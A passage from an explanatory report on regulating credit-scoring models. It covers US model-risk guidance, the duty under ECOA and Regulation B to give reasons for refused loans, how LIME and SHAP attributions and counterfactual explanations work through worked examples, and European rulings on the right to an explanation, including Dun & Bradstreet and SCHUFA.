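Examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under the new text, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote makes an exception for violations of law and for "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank has never back-tested its credit model, an examiner therefore cannot object simply because the guidance recommends outcomes analysis. She has to show that the omission is unsafe or unsound, or that it breaks a law.

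In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) defended the change, saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that rapidly changing technology may need a different approach. The PSI example partly supports her view. A single legal limit of 0.10 for all banks would be a poor rule, because it would make small lenders respond to random variation and let large ones ignore real changes.

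The critics worry more about what an examiner can do when a bank monitors badly than about numbers. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It points out that one AI agent's output can become another's input, so an error can spread through a whole process. It also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That finding adds little to the case for binding guidance, because it concerns whether agencies must submit a text to Congress, and a text can be a rule in that sense without binding any bank.

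Some politicians want bank supervisors to have firmer powers. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In October 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she warned these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

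The disagreement is partly about which harms supervisors should prevent. Bowman said the Federal Reserve is prioritizing problems that lead to a bank's failure. A credit model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers may never threaten the bank, which loses only the interest it would have earned. Other laws give those borrowers some protection, such as by requiring the bank to give reasons for a refusal, but under SR 26-2 the bank faces little pressure to look for the mistake.

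A binding rule could require each bank to set its own limits before it uses a model, record every breach and explain its response. A lender with 100 applicants a month could then choose a higher limit than one with 10,000. Some banks would choose limits too loose to ever be breached, so the rule would work only if examiners could reject a bank's limits as well as check that it had some.

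## Giving reasons for a refused loan in the United States

A bank may never notice that its model refuses reliable borrowers, but since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give applicants reasons when they refuse them. The Act, which also bans discrimination in lending, makes no exception for models that the lender cannot interpret. Lenders that use such models rely on post-hoc explanations, which can give different main reasons for the same refusal.

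### What a lender must tell the applicant

Under the U.S. Code (2021), a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses the loan, it can send its reasons at once or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under the text of the Act on OpenJurist, a statement of reasons is sufficient only if it "contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action also includes closing a customer's account or lowering her credit limit.

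The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which requires the lender to state its principal reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the passage under which it is not enough for a lender to cite its internal standards or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score (for example, "You scored 640 and we require 660").

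The Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help her.
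- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

Some notices are hard to use because they name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. An applicant can guess that "length of residence" means hers was too short, but she may not know whether "number of accounts" means she has too many or too few.

If software scores an application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the software passes an applicant and the officer refuses her, the notice must give the officer's reasons, even if the software also took points off her score. The lender can comply only if its records show which stage she failed.

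A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if one is the number of recent credit inquiries). According to the CFPB, disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons. The factors explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason.

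As in Ana's case, a correct reason can also help an applicant spot wrong data. For example, an applicant with 20 years of credit history who is told that the loan was refused because of "length of credit history" can see that the lender's data may be wrong.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

Lenders began to use complex algorithms that could prevent them from accurately identifying their reasons for refusing a loan. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022), addressed to the authorities that enforce consumer finance law, stated that these lenders still had to give specific reasons.

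Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. Another CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023), explained that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the nearest reason on the form when that is not the real one. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that people in that profession earn less. A lender that lowers a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop rather than just write "purchasing history".

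The shopping example has a precedent from 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit based on behaviour that included visits to pawn shops and night clubs.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, according to a count by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)). In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau gave three reasons that applied to all 67:

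- It now wants to issue guidance only where that is necessary and reduces the cost of compliance.
- It is cutting back its own enforcement, so it has no pressing need for guidance.
- Nobody has a strong claim to rely on guidance, because guidance generally binds nobody.

The Bureau did not identify any particular error in the two circulars on credit reasons. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would continue to review the documents. The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both as withdrawn in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* on 2 April 2026.

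Lenders must still give reasons despite the withdrawal of the circulars, because the circulars did not create that duty. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on lenders.

| Text | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Binding law | In force |
| Regulation B | Binding rule | In force, with amendments on other subjects |
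| Official commentary | The Bureau's interpretation of the rule; the Act protects lenders who follow it in good faith | In force |
| Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Policy statements that bind no lender | Withdrawn |

Most of the second circular's argument rests on the commentary, including the requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors scored. A court could therefore reach the same conclusion about the applicant's profession without the circular. Lenders no longer have the Bureau's own view of such cases, and a lender that writes "insufficient projected income" can argue a little more easily that this reason was accurate.

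Weaker enforcement probably matters more. The Bureau said in 2025 that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general, bank supervisors and the Federal Trade Commission can still act, and applicants can sue. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court, though judges don't have to follow them.

The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. None concerns the duty to give reasons, but one affects how applicants can use them. The Bureau removed the "effects test", under which a neutral criterion could be unlawful if it disadvantaged one sex or ethnic group more than another. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that the rule still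 covers neutral criteria that a lender intentionally uses as proxies for such characteristics. If women received the reason "type of shop" far more often than men, that pattern alone would no longer show a breach of Regulation B. They would need evidence of intent, which a notice with four short reasons is unlikely to contain.

### How LIME and SHAP produce reasons

A lender that uses a scorecard can identify the reasons for a refusal from the points. The CFPB does not prescribe a method for models that lack such points. Lenders can use feature attributions for these models, and the two best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP.

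Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME explains one applicant's score by approximating how the model behaves on similar applications. It creates many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies most like the original counting most. The weights in this sum are the explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can give different weights. The user also has to decide how similar a copy must be to count.

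Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. It treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 660, and its model gives an applicant called Ben 640. The model has three inputs: utilisation (U), which is the share of his credit limits that Ben has used, the length of his credit history (H) and his income (I). Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in the set S have Ben's values and the others have the values of people in the comparison group. With all the lender's applicants as that group, the averages are:

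| Inputs set to Ben's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| U | 660 |
| H | 690 |
| I | 710 |
| U and H | 630 |
| U and I | 680 |
| H and I | 700 |
| U, H and I | 640 |

The effect of an input depends on when it enters the calculation. If Ben's utilisation comes first, the average falls by 40 points, from 700 to 660. If it comes after his history length, the average falls by 60, from 690 to 630, perhaps because the model penalises heavy borrowing more in people with short histories. Neither figure has a better claim to be utilisation's share, so Shapley's formula averages over every possible order:

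φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change when i joins them. For utilisation this gives:

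| Inputs already set to Ben's values | Change when utilisation is added | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 − 700 = −40 | 1/3 | −13.3 |
| H | 630 − 690 = −60 | 1/6 | −10.0 |
| I | 680 − 710 = −30 | 1/6 | −5.0 |
| H and I | 640 − 700 = −60 | 1/3 | −20.0 |
| Total | | 1 | −48.3 |

The same calculation gives −23.3 for history length and +11.7 for income. Apart from rounding, the three shares add up to −60, the difference between Ben's score of 640 and the average of 700. The lender would name utilisation as the main reason and history length as another. Ben's income raised his score, so it is not a reason for the refusal.

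Shapley's formula is attractive because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never changes the result gets zero, and if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models. These conditions cover only how to divide v among the inputs and do not help a lender choose v, which depends on the comparison group.

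The full calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, from eight averages for three inputs to more than a billion for 30. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample, although faster exact methods exist for models made of decision trees.

### Who the applicant is compared with

Now suppose the lender compares Ben only with the applicants it approved. The model and Ben's application are the same as before, but the averages change:

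| Inputs set to Ben's values | All applicants | Approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 720 |
| U | 660 | 700 |
| H | 690 | 670 |
| I | 710 | 715 |
| U and H | 630 | 650 |
| U and I | 680 | 690 |
| H and I | 700 | 660 |
| U, H and I | 640 | 640 |

Shapley's formula then divides a difference of 80 points instead of 60:

| Input | Share against all applicants | Share against approved applicants |
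|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −48.3 | −20.8 |
| History length | −23.3 | −50.8 |
| Income | +11.7 | −8.3 |

History length is now the main reason, and income now counts against Ben instead of in his favour. This could happen if the lender refuses many people new to credit, who have short histories and hardly any card debt. Without them, the comparison group has longer histories and higher utilisation, so Ben's short history stands out more and his utilisation stands out less.

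Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but they could lead Ben to do different things. He can lower his utilisation within weeks by paying off a card, but he can only wait for his credit history to get longer. A notice with room for four reasons would list both factors under either explanation, but would mention income only under the second. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice of comparison group could determine which factors appear on the notice at all.

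The CFPB allows a lender to identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. The approved applicants in Ben's example are a wider group than those just above the pass mark, so a lender that used them would have to show that its results were substantially similar.

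Even the two comparisons that the Bureau names can give different main reasons for the same refusal on a plain scorecard. Suppose a refused applicant gets 20 points for utilisation and 10 for history length. All applicants average 45 and 25 points, so she falls short by 25 on utilisation and 15 on history length. Applicants just above the pass mark average 30 and 28, so she falls short of them by 10 and 18. The main reason for refusing her changes from utilisation to history length, and the lender may use either comparison.

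On such a scorecard, SHAP gives the same numbers as the Bureau's method. The points for one factor do not depend on the others, so the order of the inputs does not matter, and each factor's share is the applicant's points minus the group's average. SHAP therefore extends lenders' existing method to models whose inputs interact. It has the same weakness, because someone still has to choose the group.

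The commentary lets lenders with different systems choose a comparison group that suits them, but it also lets a lender try several groups and keep the one whose reasons sound best. A lender could prevent this by settling on a group before it uses the model, much as a hospital can settle on a definition of sepsis, and by logging the group with each notice so that an examiner could recalculate the reasons.

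### Inputs that overlap

Credit data contains many inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the lender replaces utilisation with three inputs: card balances, the share of limits used and the number of cards near their limit. If the model relies on them equally and simply adds their effects, each gets a third of utilisation's 48.3 points, or about 16. History length, at 23.3, then becomes the main reason when Ben is compared with all applicants, even though card debt lowers his score by as much as before. The lender can avoid this by adding up the points for related inputs before it ranks the reasons, but it then has to decide which inputs belong together.

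Overlap also complicates v. SHAP has to fill in the inputs not yet set to Ben's values. It can take them from anyone in the comparison group, but this may produce impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Or it can take them only from people who resemble Ben on the inputs already set. This avoids impossible people, but it can give a share to an input the model never uses.

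Suppose a model uses credit utilisation and ignores the applicant's postcode, and people in her postcode tend to have high utilisation. The average score is 700, the average in her postcode is 680, and her own utilisation gives her a score of 640.

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Others taken from anyone | Others taken from similar people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 700 |
| Postcode | 700 | 680 |
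| Utilisation | 640 | 640 |
| Both | 640 | 640 |
| Share of postcode | 0 | −10 |
| Share of utilisation | −60 | −50 |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that this choice depends on the purpose, and that explanations of a credit model, one of its examples, should follow the model. US law is consistent with this, because the CFPB requires reasons to relate only to factors that the system actually scored. A notice that cited the postcode here would be wrong, and would also suggest a form of discrimination that the model does not directly carry out. But the other calculation can still be useful to an investigator looking for hidden proxies, who might want to know that utilisation and postcode are linked.

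### When the methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 per cent of whom said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of them made up of German credit records. They checked how many of the most important inputs two methods shared, whether the methods ranked them in the same order, and whether they agreed on which inputs raised or lowered the result. Disagreement was common and tended to be worse for more complex models.

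In an online study, Krishna and colleagues also showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a familiar method, or did not know how to decide. There were few interviews and not all participants were lenders, so the percentages may not hold for banks. LIME and SHAP explanations can also differ even when both are calculated correctly, because LIME describes how the model behaves for cases similar to the applicant's, while SHAP compares her with a group.

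In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied attribution methods, such as SHAP, whose shares add up to the total and which treat sums of models consistently. They proved that, for flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model would respond to a change in an input.

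For example, suppose the length of credit history is the only input that matters, Ben has four years of it, and the average score is 680. He scores 640 under each of two models, so his history gets a share of −40 in both. Although the shares are the same, a fifth year would raise his score to 650 under one model and lower it to 635 under the other.

This result is less damaging for credit than it first appears, because lenders can constrain a model so that a longer history never lowers a score, which rules out the second model. The law also requires lenders only to name the factors that counted, not to predict what would change the decision. But the CFPB described notices as a way for people to learn how to improve their credit, and an attribution alone may mislead them about that. A counterfactual explanation addresses this more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question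 and then testing the model on it, for example by rescoring Ben with a fifth year of history.

SHAP shares can mislead about which inputs mattered more even when they are computed exactly. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) starts from such cases. It keeps Shapley's formula but defines v differently, and reports that this avoids all the known failures. The new definition suits questions about which inputs are enough to guarantee a model's decision. A lender that adopted it would still need to check whether the resulting reasons are similar enough to those from the Bureau's methods.

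Deliberate faults are harder to catch because someone can build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020).

The most relevant evidence for lenders comes from tests on credit models. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research non-profit FinRegLab and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University tested explainability tools from seven companies, as well as open-source methods, on models that predicted default from credit records. The models ranged from a simple logistic regression, which resembles a scorecard, to complex ones with hundreds of inputs.

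To test faithfulness, the researchers changed the inputs that a tool had named as reasons and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell by more than when they changed inputs at random. Some tools passed this test even on complex models, but others did much worse, and no tool was best at everything. Tools also named different inputs for the same applicant, partly because some inputs overlapped. For example, one tool might name card balances and another credit utilisation.

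These results are encouraging for post-hoc explanations, but the test is fairly lenient. A tool can do better than random choice and still omit the most important reason, an omission Regulation B forbids. The companies also volunteered, so their tools may be better than the average lender's. A lender can learn more by running the same test on its own model and applicants, and repeating it whenever the model changes.

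### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should avoid these difficulties by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether their own case is one of them.

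Rudin's argument works best against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME does. SHAP does not replace the model, and its shares for Ben are exact. However, a lender could choose an unsuitable comparison group, or Ben could mistake the shares for advice. The argument is still relevant to large models, because SHAP software has to estimate the shares for them.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, interpretable models don't predict less well than black-box models, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition for explaining black-box models, using records of roughly 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit. Rudin's team instead submitted an interpretable model that grouped related inputs into small scorecards and combined their results. The team reported that this model was about as accurate as the black-box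 models they had tried.

One dataset is weak evidence, but a larger comparison also supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of generalised additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a lender can see how many points each level of credit utilisation is worth.

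Older interpretable models can lose some accuracy. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Logistic regression, a standard tool for building scorecards, did worse than random forests and combinations of several models. This is consistent with Kruschel and colleagues, because modern additive models can fit curved relationships that ordinary logistic regression misses.

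Defenders of complex models reply that even a small gain in prediction is worth having. If a lender makes 100,000 loans, 4 per cent of borrowers default and each default costs $5,000, a model that prevents one in twenty of those defaults saves $1 million. Better prediction can also help applicants whom a simpler model would wrongly refuse. And interpretable models are not always easy to read. An additive model with 300 curves may be clear to a validator but not to a borrower.

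A lender can measure how much better its complex model performs by running an interpretable model as a challenger. If the two perform equally well, the case for the complex model is weak, because the lender accepts doubtful explanations without any gain in performance. If the complex model is clearly better, the lender can keep it and test its explanations as FinRegLab did. The Bank for International Settlements paper on explainability takes a similar view. Given the results so far, it seems reasonable to expect a lender to show a gain in performance before it uses a model it can't interpret.

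Even with an interpretable model, which reason comes first can depend on the comparison the lender uses, as the scorecard with two permitted comparisons showed. But the lender could give each applicant her points for every factor and the points available, so that she could make the comparison herself. Regulation B does not require this disclosure, and lenders have reasons to resist it, since competitors could copy the scorecard and some applicants might adjust their answers to fit it.

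## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet judgment and the right to an explanation in Europe

European credit agencies also object to disclosing how they score people, usually by calling their formulas trade secrets. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, limited this defence in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judgment interprets the GDPR, so it applies beyond credit. It could also help someone like Ana, who was refused without anyone opening her file.

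### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal was puzzling because CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it withheld part of the answer because it considered its algorithm a trade secret, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

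CK complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least had not properly explained why it couldn't. But the decision left open what exactly she should receive. When CK tried to have it enforced, the Vienna Administrative Court had to work this out. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the case, lists what the Vienna court thought she should get at least:

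- the data the agency had processed for each factor
- the formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as all ages from 30 to 39
- the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers.

In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much a company has to explain, and whether it can refuse because of trade secrets.

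### What the company must explain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

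The CJEU read Article 15 in light of Article 22, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing how it was made. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to tell which of her data the company used and how. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

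The German consumer federation vzbv noted that the Court gave no concrete list of what must be disclosed. Austria's data protection authority told the credit agencies' trade association in a letter that a general description would probably not be enough and that the information must relate to the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

The words "actually applied" also make the right depend on records. An agency that no longer has the data and model version behind a score can describe its usual method but cannot show how it produced that particular score. This is a practical risk because disputes over scores can last for years. In a dispute that began in 2018, the German agency SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the score.

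### When a score counts as a decision

CK's phone operator refused her, and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the assessment. The CJEU had already considered this arrangement in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA had scored a woman who then failed to get a loan. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

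The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to provide the information it holds, and any such duty would fall on the bank, which generally does not have the information.

How much reliance is enough remains disputed. TeamBank, the lender in the SCHUFA case, argued that the score was one consideration among many. When the case returned to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, the court still found TeamBank's reliance sufficient, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a court in Bayreuth presumes that SCHUFA's scores determine the outcome unless SCHUFA shows otherwise, and a court in Leipzig considers it enough that there is an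 abstract risk of the scores doing so.

The 2023 ruling also cast doubt on the legal basis for scoring in Germany, because German law regulated how companies used a score but not how agencies created it. Parliament has since replaced that provision with § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. The new section takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to iff (2026), a comment on the new consumer credit law. The committee text published by the Bundestag covers both creating and using scores. People will still enforce their right to an explanation under the GDPR.

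Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right for people affected by decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. They will be able to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In practice, the right will take effect when the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027.

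Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a person takes part. If a bank employee weighs a score against an applicant's payslips and refuses the loan, the applicant could rely on Article 86 even if the score was not decisive. But the bank may know little about how the agency computed the score, so the gap the CJEU closed in 2023 could reappear. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so fully automated refusals fall mainly under the GDPR. CDBF suggests that courts may use the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to interpret the new right.

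### How far trade secrets protect the company

A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the Vienna court had in mind. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access where disclosure would endanger a trade secret, but it did not say how much weight a secret deserves. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and it cannot leave the person with no information.

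Agencies have found it hard to benefit from this procedure. In May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court rejected one agency's claim because it had neither specified its secrets nor submitted them, despite repeated requests. The agency also said it held no specific scoring data on the complainant, but PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the proceedings revealed it had sent his scores to companies in 2016 and 2018.

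German courts have differed on how much SCHUFA must disclose about its scores. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) requires SCHUFA to explain which inputs affected the score, in what way and with what weight. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court let SCHUFA keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret, but required it to rank the factors by their influence and explain how changes in the data would alter the score. The score in that case was 85.96 per cent, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The parties could still appeal.

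An applicant can easily read a ranking of the factors behind her score, but she cannot tell from it whether the first factor lowered the score by fifty points or five. The order of factors in a feature attribution can also depend on the comparison group, so she cannot verify the ranking if that group is secret. An authority that sees the confidential material could verify it for her.

In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that general economic statistics do not become one person's data when a credit agency uses them to score him. A man had argued that the statistical values behind his score were his personal data because they were linked to his age and home. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court left open whether agencies must disclose such values as part of the logic of an automated decision.

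The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data and new rules on automated decisions. These were still proposals when the Austrian court ruled.

### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

The CJEU suggested one way to make an explanation intelligible, which is to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The method looks for the smallest change in the input that reverses the decision:

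minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here x is the person's data, x′ is the changed data, f is the model's score, t is the pass mark and d measures the size of the change.

Suppose an agency scores phone customers with the formula 50 + 4a − 5b, where a is the number of years at the current address and b is debt in thousands of euros. The pass mark is 50. Clara has lived at her address for three years and owes €4,000, so she scores 50 + 12 − 20 = 42 and needs eight more points to pass. Either two more years at her address or €1,600 less debt would be enough.

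To decide which change is smaller, the agency has to compare years with euros. It can divide each change by how much customers typically differ on that measure, but the answer then depends on who the customers are.

| Change | New score | Size if customers typically differ by 4 years and €2,000 | Size if customers typically differ by 2 years and €4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years at the address | 50 + 20 − 20 = 50 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
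| €1,600 less debt | 50 + 12 − 12 = 50 | 1,600/2,000 = 0.8 | 1,600/4,000 = 0.4 |

Clara would learn from the first group of customers that she should have stayed longer at her address, and from the second that she should have owed less. Both answers are correct, as are others, such as one more year at the address combined with €800 less debt.

The Court's remark is broader than this method, because the Court did not limit it to the smallest change, or even to changes that reverse the decision. The agency could tell Clara that each year adds four points and each €1,000 of debt subtracts five, and she could then work out every option herself. But this would reveal most of the formula, and a model whose inputs interact has no fixed rates like these.

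A counterfactual reveals less, but it can still expose a trade secret. If Clara knows that the agency simply adds up points for the two inputs, she can use her two answers to work out the whole rule, which is that customers pass when 4a is at least 5b. A competitor would need far more answers to reconstruct a model with hundreds of inputs.

### Advice that hides an error, or expires

An agency that can choose between valid answers may pick one that conceals a mistake. Suppose Clara has lived at her address for nine years, but the agency's records show a shorter time. If it told her that she needed two more years there, she would notice the error at once, but if it told her to reduce her debt, she would probably start saving. The judgment offers some protection because the agency must also make clear which data it used, so a counterfactual alone should not be enough.

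Many people also cannot make the change that an explanation suggests. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses complaints to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, after SCHUFA changed its scoring system. A 22-year-old objected that the score counted his short history against him. Others complained that they lost points for companies' credit enquiries when they could not control how many were made.

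A program can restrict its search to changes a person can make. This helps Clara if she mainly wants a phone contract. But if she wants to contest the refusal, she may most need to know about the factor she can't change, for example because it suggests age discrimination.

Advice can also become outdated when the agency updates its model. Suppose Clara pays off €1,600, but the agency meanwhile changes its formula to 50 + 3a − 6b. She now scores 50 + 9 − 14.4 = 44.6 and is below the pass mark again, although she did exactly what the explanation suggested. One man told advisers that SCHUFA's old system had raised his rating and the new one cut it sharply a day later.

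SCHUFA's new score uses twelve criteria with published points, instead of more than 250 possible factors, so people can calculate it themselves. Yet the consumer federation vzbv found that some people still could not tell why their rating had fallen. The published points explain the new score, but any change from the old score also depends on the old model. vzbv looked only at particularly striking cases, so its analysis does not show how common these problems are.

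### Faults that affect everyone scored

Suppose the agency's software resets a person's time at their address to zero whenever a city renames their street. Clara could see this in her explanation and have her record corrected. The agency might then fix the software, or only her record. Her neighbours wouldn't learn about the error unless they also asked for an explanation.

Clara would be less likely to recognise a fault in the model itself. Suppose people with debts pay their phone bills more reliably than the agency assumes, and the right deduction is two points per €1,000 instead of five. She would then have passed with 54 points. From a faithful explanation, she would learn that she lost 20 points because of her debt, but not that the deduction was too large. The agency could discover the mistake by back-testing.

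The Vienna court wanted CK to receive other people's scores. These would have helped a little, but she would also have needed the data behind them to check whether the agency had treated everyone alike. An authority can obtain both the scores and the data. In a dispute over trade secrets, it only decides how much one person may see, but it can open a wider investigation if something looks wrong.

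Even a person who finds a fault may be unable to have the score corrected. LG Landshut's *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025) treats a score as a value judgment, which cannot be incorrect. On this view, Clara could correct the number of years at her address but not the points given for each year.

One person's case can still expose a fault in how a company treats everyone. SCHUFA answered the woman in the 2018 dispute with standard text, so the Wiesbaden court's objection to that text should apply to anyone else who received it. But one case cannot reveal that a factor, such as Clara's debt, has the wrong weight.

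Consumer groups can learn something about credit scoring by pooling complaints. vzbv found that people repeatedly objected to losing points for moving house or switching providers. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts thought his score of 695 was far too low. But the complaints cannot show whether people who move or switch pay less reliably. SCHUFA's critics can't check this because they lack payment records for a large number of people, which SCHUFA has.

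The CJEU held in 2023 that a national law authorising automated scoring must require companies to use appropriate statistical methods and minimise errors. An authority could enforce this by demanding SCHUFA's back-test results, broken down by criterion, but a person who asks about her own score has no clear right to see those results.

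## Heat maps and the clinicians who use them

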